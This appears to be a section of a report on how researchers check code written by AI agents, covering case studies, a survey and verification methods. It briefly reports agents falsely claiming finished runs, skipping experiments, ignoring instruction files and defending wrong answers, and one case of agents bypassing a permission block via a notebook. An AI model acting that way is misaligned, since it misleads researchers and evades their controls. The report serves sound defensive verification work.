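*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) presents the corrected formula and the resulting predictions. The project took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student. This suggests that much of the time saved depended on his expertise.

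An expert who already knows the answer can also catch a false negative. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the physicist Alex Lupsasca tested GPT-5 Pro by asking it for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. After about five minutes, the model answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca knew this was wrong because he had recently found three himself.

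In a new session, Lupsasca first gave the model a simpler version of the equation, for empty space without the black hole. It solved that version, and when he repeated his original question, it found the correct symmetries. The simpler problem may have helped, but the second session might also have succeeded by chance. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results can depend on small details of the prompts. They also report that GPT-5 sometimes defends its mistakes vigorously, so a physicist who didn't already know the answer might have accepted the first result.

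An AI agent can make convincing errors when it prepares a simulation. *FUSION* (2026), which presents an agent for nuclear-physics programs, gives the example of a general-purpose assistant that used the wrong convention for the size of a nucleus. Every radius in its input file was 22% too large, but the program still printed a smooth curve without any warning. The FUSION agent instead starts from a verified input file and has to pass a numerical check before it reports a result.

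Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* has a similar account from a researcher named Shih, whose project used AI to simplify mathematical expressions. Claude did the hands-on work a student would normally do, but it sometimes repeated mistakes, and Shih had to supervise it carefully.

### Selected successes and commercial interests

Almost all of these accounts describe projects that eventually succeeded. Li and colleagues collected theirs after the work was done and acknowledge that the sample is not representative. Scientists who gave up on an agent had less reason to write a case study, although Feldman and Ewels both mention failed attempts in 2025. The accounts therefore show what can go wrong and how a persistent expert may find it, but they can't be used to estimate how often such projects succeed.

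OpenAI sells the agents used in many of the projects, and some of its employees contributed to three of the eight accounts. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* notes that the collection is part of OpenAI's wider push into science. Anthropic published Schwartz's account of its model, and several contributors to the GPT-5 report work at OpenAI. MinosAI has a commercial interest in HelixForge and keeps the source code private, so outsiders cannot inspect the corrected version.

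These interests give more reason to doubt the claimed time savings than the reports of failure, which do not help sell the products. The experts may also overestimate how much their own judgement contributed, since none of them ran the same project without it for comparison. The accounts are still unusually useful because they describe specific errors, and several come with published code from before and after correction.

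Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce all the results. Reports of which agents people used also conflict, without explanation. According to OpenAI's summary of the collection, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), five projects used Codex alone and three used it with Claude Code. In his account of the STAR project and his two libraries, Ferguson mentions only Claude Code and states that the team used it throughout. These accounts are not a sound basis for deciding which company's agent is more reliable.

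A new experiment, such as training a model by a new method, is also harder to check than most of these projects because there is no earlier output to match. In the simplest of the eight, Ho asked GPT-5.2 and later GPT-5.6 to speed up HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA reads, without changing a single byte of its output. The agents reduced its running time by 31% with almost no human help after the initial prompt.

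Fred Hutch suggests writing a slow but obviously correct version of part of the program and comparing the fast version with it. This could catch errors the agent introduces while making the code faster. It would be less useful against a misunderstanding of the scientific question, particularly if the same agent writes both versions.

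## How researchers check agent-written code, and which checks catch what

Philip Ewels spent a month matching RustQC's output to that of the original tools. Few researchers report checking AI-written code so thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from a July and August 2025 survey of researchers who program. Each respondent described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool, and how they had decided whether its output was acceptable. Just over half said they ran the code. Very few mentioned automated tests or asking another person to review the code.

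### What researchers say they checked

To count how often each check was mentioned, one of the three researchers read about a fifth of the accounts and drafted a list of checks. All three then labelled 25 accounts independently, refined the definitions, and repeated this with another 25. Their agreement reached 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The first researcher labelled the rest alone, except for 16 ambiguous accounts that all three settled together. An account could be labelled with several checks. They left out 21 accounts that were too vague to label, so the shares below are out of 506.

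| Check mentioned | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Used a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
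| Asked another person | 10 | 2.0% |
| Calculated by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

These labels depend on what people wrote. "I tested it" counts as running the code unless the respondent mentioned a test suite. Someone who wrote only that they looked at a plot doesn't count as having run the code, although they must have done so, so the true shares are probably higher. Elsewhere in the survey, 28.7% of the same respondents said they regularly use unit tests (small automatic tests of single functions), about ten times the share who mentioned a test suite here. Those who didn't mention tests here may have left them out of their answers or may not have written any for this code.

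Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, compared with 7 of the 55 accounts of statistical analysis. One respondent said that the longer and more complicated a job gets, the more they resort to "just running the code and seeing what happens."

Respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the output, from 1 to 5. These ratings had no reliable relation to which checks they reported, or to how many (a correlation of 0.05). The ratings rose with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task without it (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some people may trust the tool instead of checking its output, or that their short answers may omit checks they made. The data fit both explanations, and either way, a researcher's confidence in their evaluation is weak evidence that they checked the code well.

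Nearly all the survey's respondents worked in the United States, and they volunteered through mailing lists and online communities. The survey is mostly about chatbots. ChatGPT was the main tool for 312 respondents and Claude Code for only seven. Running a chatbot's code at least gives the researcher new information, but an agent has usually run its code already, so a researcher who only confirms that it runs is repeating the agent's check.

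O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI. A hand calculation, an older program or a colleague's reading does this, but just running the code, looking at its output or asking the same AI to explain it does not. Getting outside evidence can take little work. For example, one respondent ran the code on two small invented data files whose correct answers were easy to work out.

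### The checks applied to the classifier

In the classifier project, the agent ran one seed instead of five, and 400 of the 1,000 test items also appear in the training data. The table gives each check's result on that project, the kind of evidence behind the check, and the resources it requires.

| Check | Result for the classifier | Evidence for the check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare seeds, steps and files with a list | Four seeds missing | Reasoning | Minutes to write |
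| Recompute the score from saved predictions | 82%, as reported | Case reports | Minutes |
| Search for items in both data files | 400 repeated items | Reasoning | Seconds to minutes |
| Train on random labels | 70% instead of 50% | Reasoning | One training run |
| Check the loss before training | No fault found | Planted faults and a case report | Seconds |
| Train on one small batch | No fault found | Measurement on planted faults | Usually seconds |
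| Run a baseline with a known score | 85% instead of 75% | Case reports | At least one training run |
| Compare with a trusted program | No fault found if both read the same files | Case reports | Finding or writing that program |
| Check rules learned from working programs | No fault found | Measurement on 20 real errors | Recording a similar working program |

### Missing runs and unsupported numbers

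To catch a false completion claim, the researcher writes down before the run what a finished job must leave behind, and a script compares that list with what exists. Suppose the list for the classifier asks for seeds 1 to 5, with 10,000 training steps and a file of 1,000 predictions for each. The script subtracts the seeds it finds from the seeds it expects:

{1, 2, 3, 4, 5} − {1} = {2, 3, 4, 5}

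The script reports that four seeds are missing. If the debug run stopped after 100 steps, it reports that too, so nobody has to notice the words "debug mode" in a log.

A script that runs automatically does not depend on the agent following instructions. An instruction to double-check is easier to write, but Mehta's general prompts to think or test first made almost no difference, and at Lossfunk, Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction file.

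The agent must not be able to edit the list. Running the script from a separate account is safer than marking a file as read-only, because an agent may find a way around a restriction. Goodfire saw agents try to install software through the shell, get blocked by permissions, and then run the same command through a notebook, where the block did not apply.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. If a check in this system cannot finish its comparison, it reports an inconclusive result, never a pass. The same rule would suit any completeness script, where it would make a missing or unreadable log count against the claim.

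A list of files does not show that their contents are right. If an agent copied one run's predictions into five files, a script that only counts files would not detect this, so the script should also check that the predictions differ between seeds.

The script can also recompute the headline figures from the saved predictions. For the classifier, this gives 820 correct out of 1,000, which confirms the 82%, but the check would expose a mistake in the scoring code. Two of the real PyTorch bugs in *torchtest2* are scoring mistakes. One program compared arrays of mismatched shapes when it calculated accuracy, and another never reset a running total of the loss. Recomputing is possible only if the agent saved the raw results, as the agents in the 936-agent study did with their ledger.

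### Leaks from the training data

An overlap check computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every item in both data files and counts the hashes that appear in both. For the classifier, it would find all 400 repeated items. The researcher could then score only the other 600 and get the true accuracy of 70%.

This search finds only exact copies. A photograph saved at another size has a different fingerprint, as does a sentence with an extra space. Two scans of the same patient also have different fingerprints, but a model trained on one may recognise the other. Researchers can remove trivial differences before searching, or compare patient numbers instead of scans, but only if they anticipate the problem.

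Training on random labels can reveal a leak even when nobody knows where to look. The researcher replaces every label with the result of a coin toss and trains the model as usual. The only thing left to learn is which label each particular item has, so a sound pipeline should score about 50% on the test set. In the classifier project, the model can memorise the random labels of the 400 repeated items but has to guess the other 600:

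score = (400 + 300) / 1,000 = 70%

With 1,000 test items, a score from pure guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so luck does not explain 70%.

Both copies of an item must keep the same random label. If the researcher shuffles only the training labels, the labels the model memorises for the 400 items will match their true labels about half the time. The score is then (200 + 300) / 1,000 = 50%, and the test misses the leak. The researcher can avoid this by computing each random label from the item's fingerprint, for example 0 if the fingerprint is even and 1 if it is odd.

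The test is also insensitive to small leaks. If a share f of the test items also occurs in the training data, the expected score is:

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

If 20 of 1,000 test items were repeated from the training data, the score would rise only from 50% to 51%, which is well within chance variation. The direct search would find all 20 if they were exact copies. A model that has not memorised its training labels will score about 50% with or without a leak, so the researcher should check its accuracy on the training data first.

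Random labels can expose leaks that a comparison of files would miss. Suppose someone added an input column calculated from the label. If random labels replace the real ones before that calculation, the model can read them from the column and will score far above 50%.

### Faults in the training code

*torchtest2* credits Karpathy's 2019 recipe with two quick checks that a researcher can make before a long run. One compares the loss before training with the value expected from a model that knows nothing. A classifier with C classes should then give each of them a probability of about 1/C. Its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer, should be:

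−ln(1/C) = ln C

Before training, a classifier's expected loss is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. A much higher value means that the model is giving high probability to wrong classes. This is worth investigating but does not prove a fault, because some standard models start this way. With ten classes, two networks in a widely used library start at two to six times the expected loss under their default settings.

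The right comparison for a pretrained model is a correctly loaded copy. Wen and colleagues found that one framework swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices when it loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so their shape did not change and nothing crashed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 (ln 200,000) from guessing evenly among 200,000 possible tokens.

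The loss then fell as usual, and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training. A coding agent found the fault by reading the loading code, but a researcher who knew what the starting loss should be could have noticed it at the first step.

The other check is to train the model on one small batch of examples until it gets nearly all of them right. If it can't memorise a handful of examples, something is preventing it from learning. *torchtest2* measured how many faults this check catches by planting 17 kinds of silent fault in working models. A fault counted as detected only if the check failed on the faulty model and passed on the healthy one. The main set had 103 models, and the second had 191 models from families not used in developing the tool.

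| Check | Faults detected, main set | Faults detected, new families |
|---|---|---|
| One training step runs and gives a finite loss | 3% | 0% |
| Overfit one batch | 24% | 22% |
| Monitor the loss, weights and gradients for 100 steps | 43% | 48% |
| All 18 checks in the tool | 78% | 78% |

The check in the first row is close to what many survey respondents seem to mean when they write that the code ran. It detects almost none of the planted faults here, as expected, because they were of kinds that do not usually crash a program.

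Overfitting one batch caught faults that stop learning altogether. In the main set, it detected 89% of the cases where the learning rate was zero. It never detected an unused layer or an unused attention mask (which marks the positions a language model should disregard), because the rest of the network could still memorise a few examples.

The tool's fuller set of checks includes one for whether examples in a batch affect one another. It replaces one example and checks whether the model's outputs for the others stay the same. This exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm. The code sometimes combined information from one image with parts of another, so a prediction could depend on which other images were in the batch. The bug could not be seen in the loss curve, but running the same image alone and in a batch of four confirmed it.

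Running all 18 checks took a median of one second on a laptop. The checks failed 4% of the healthy models in the main set and 6% in the new families, and many more healthy models received warnings. *torchtest2* therefore recommends looking for changes in the results, because a warning that appears after an edit is more informative than one that was always there. This suits work with agents, since the researcher can run the checks before and after each set of changes.

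The 78% would be a poor guide to real projects. *torchtest2* also examined 27 real silent errors, made up of the nine PyTorch bugs from public reports and 18 training errors from a second collection. A tool that tests the model could catch only six of them. The tool's author could recreate five of those six, and the tool flagged all five. The author also designed the planted faults, which may have favoured the tool.

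The classifier would pass both of Karpathy's checks because the fault is in the data files. Its initial loss would be about 0.69, and it would memorise a small batch.

### Comparing with a known result

Reproducing a known baseline tests the data, the training and the scoring at once. Suppose the researcher trains the baseline from the classifier example, which scores 75% on a clean test set, using the agent's files. If it also memorises the repeated items, it gets all 400 of those right and 75% of the other 600:

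(400 + 450) / 1,000 = 85%

A baseline score ten points above the published figure is as much of a warning as one ten points below it. Running both methods in the same pipeline also corrects the ranking. The new method's 82% looked seven points better than the baseline's published 75%, but it is three points worse than the 85% the baseline scores in that pipeline.

Running a known baseline will not reveal a fault in code that only the new method uses. The check also requires a trustworthy score for the same data and at least one extra training run. Wen and colleagues start by running a model's published recipe unchanged on a small dataset, to find problems in the recipe before they alter anything. The same step would have exposed the broken baseline at Lossfunk.

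The scientists who rebuilt STAR and MHCflurry compared their programs' output with that of complete older programs, a method called differential testing. Amazon's system applies the same method to separate parts of a training run. It checks each part against its own reference, such as the files from a model's official release or a recalculation at higher precision, which the code under test never produces.

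The system creates test cases that have an exact answer. Before loading a model, it fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight that the loading code skips is still NaN afterwards. To test the framework's model export, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero, so the exported weights must be identical to the original ones. A researcher could also fill a results table with NaN before running experiments, so that the entry for an experiment that never ran stays NaN instead of showing an old number.

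Rounding makes other comparisons inexact. For these, Wen and colleagues compute the relative error between the gradients from the framework, g, and those from the reference:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Gradients determine how each weight changes in a training step. A part of the model fails the check if the error in its gradients is more than four times the larger of two measured noise levels, one from repeating the same run and one from lower numerical precision. The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise in failed steps with a known defect. The 4.35 figure excludes steps that passed, so defects may also have caused errors too small to fail the check.

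In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks, 32 of them silent. Comparisons of individual parts with a reference found 29 of the silent problems first. Checks on whole training runs found only one first, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed those checks. In one case, the framework left the end-of-reply token out of the loss calculation, so the model did not learn to stop. In another, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old values because the updates were too small for the 16-bit number format.

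These counts come from Amazon's tests of its own system, and nobody knows how many problems the system missed. They still give good reason to distrust a falling loss curve. *TTrace* also shows a silent bug that leaves a program's loss close to that of the correct program for many steps.

A differential test can catch a fault only if the two versions don't share it. Wen and colleagues cite a test of deep-learning libraries in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. A differential test also needs a suitable reference version, and Wen and colleagues could not judge the layers of one recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because none existed yet.

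A new research method has no reference to check against, but the researcher can usually test the program with the new part switched off. It should then reproduce the baseline's numbers when run with the same seed. With the new part switched on, at least some intermediate values should change. Checking for that change would have caught the agent-written scripts in RExBench that finished without running the new experiment.

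### Planting errors to test the checks

A check that never fails may be broken. The researcher can test it by planting a known error in a copy of the files. For the classifier, the researcher can add 50 of the 600 unseen test items to a copy of the training file and rerun the overlap search. The count should rise from 400 to 450. If it stays at 400, the search may be reading the wrong file. The researcher can test the completeness script in the same way, by deleting one seed's predictions from another copy.

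Where the tolerance for rounding might hide a fault, checks in Amazon's system routinely inject that fault into a copy of their input and pass only if they detect it. *torchtest2* also plants changes that have no effect, as a control. The tool raised no new failures on any of these changes in either set of models.

Planting an error takes a few minutes, but it tests a check only against faults that somebody thought of. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the studies of agents' logs. For example, a search that finds 50 exact copies could still miss 50 items that differ by a space.

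### Rules learned from working programs

Researchers have tried for some time to automate checks for training code. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) presented a TensorFlow tool that looks for common mistakes during training. They had to work out its rules from earlier studies and programmers' questions online.

TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (*Training with Confidence*, 2025), instead learns the rules from programs that already work. It records which functions these programs call and how the model's weights change, then looks for patterns that always hold under certain conditions. For example, it might learn that every optimiser step changes the model's weights, or that certain copies of the same weights on different processors stay identical. It then monitors a new program and reports any violations.

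Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors from public bug reports and similar sources. It detected 18, each within one training iteration of the error taking effect. Detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the loss, accuracy and similar measures found only two. According to *Training with Confidence*, the violated rules pointed to the exact cause in ten cases and close to it in the other eight.

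One user's model stopped learning after they adapted the program to run on several processors. TrainCheck reported that the optimiser's step changed no weights and that there were no gradients to clear. Together, these violations suggested that the optimiser held a different set of weights from the ones the model was using.

The two errors TrainCheck missed show why other checks are still necessary. In one, training stopped early because the program had miscalculated the total number of steps. A completeness script given the right number would have caught this. In the other, the program left some weights out of a saved model. Comparing the saved weights with the originals would have revealed the omission.

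Twenty errors are a small sample, and six of them came from the study that guided the tool's design. The tool also needs a similar program that works correctly, though a short run on up to four GPUs was enough in these tests. It would miss the classifier's fault, because the training code works correctly but is given the wrong data.

### Finding the cause

Once a check has failed, the researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The new method's code is already ruled out, because the baseline doesn't use it and still scored 85% instead of 75% in the agent's pipeline. The fault must be in something the two methods share, such as the data or the scoring.

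The researcher should predict the size of the effect before testing a fix. For example, if 400 repeated items are the only reason a baseline scores too high, removing them should lower its score from 85% to about 75%. A drop of that size confirms the diagnosis.

Wen and colleagues give an example of such a prediction. A training job on eight machines had run out of memory. A small test reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, and the code suggested a formula for how much memory the faulty operation requested. The formula exactly matched all 16 requests in the logs. This match is much stronger evidence than the error disappearing after an edit, which can happen for unrelated reasons.

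Their agent traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code responsible. It began with the records of the failed job, used small tests to find the component and then the operation at fault, and reran the original job with one change to confirm the cause or the fix. A person approved the plan and confirmed each problem, so these results do not show what the agent would have achieved alone.

Intermediate values can shorten the search for a fault, as they did in the STAR project. A researcher who has no second program to compare against can still check each value against what it should be. If the classifier's training file has 5,000 different items and its test file has 1,000, the two together should contain 6,000 different items. If the program prints 5,600, then 400 items are in both files.

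Researchers can print counts with almost no effort, but changing one thing at a time requires a rerun for each change, or several reruns per change when scores vary between seeds. Both methods depend on the researcher knowing roughly what to expect, and the evidence for both comes from case reports.

### A fresh reader

The remaining approach is to have someone else read the code, usually another model. Goodfire does this in three ways for its research agents. A critic agent reviews the finished experiment for errors and weak methods, a critic watches during the run and intervenes when the agent tries to take a shortcut, or a model from another company discusses the session in a separate chat. Goodfire gives one example, in which GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment by reading the transcript, but does not report how often its critics miss errors or raise false alarms.

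The audit agent built by Bai and colleagues agreed with people far more often when it could run the code, and the referees in the 936-agent study did badly when they had only text. A reviewing model should therefore have the code and data and be able to run the code. It should probably not see the first agent's summary until it has reached its own conclusion. Amazon's second agent similarly rebuilds each finding from the raw records before a person confirms it.

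Goodfire mainly recommends letting agents work in notebooks, which keep code, results and notes in one file. Its agents tended to create a new script for every change, leaving folders full of near-duplicates with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. With a notebook, a reader can see which code produced a figure. But a notebook also keeps values in memory from code that the agent has since changed or deleted, so its results may not match the code on the page. Restarting the notebook and running everything from the top is a simple test for this, but it requires repeating the experiment.

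Goodfire also runs several agents on the same open question and treats agreement among them as a useful form of replication. This seems to overrate agreement when the agents share a model or data files, because they may then make the same mistake.

Goodfire acknowledges that people's time to check results is now the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run. It considers a backlog of unchecked experiments less serious than one of unchecked software, because researchers can continue with related questions in the meantime, but this holds only while nobody relies on the unchecked results.
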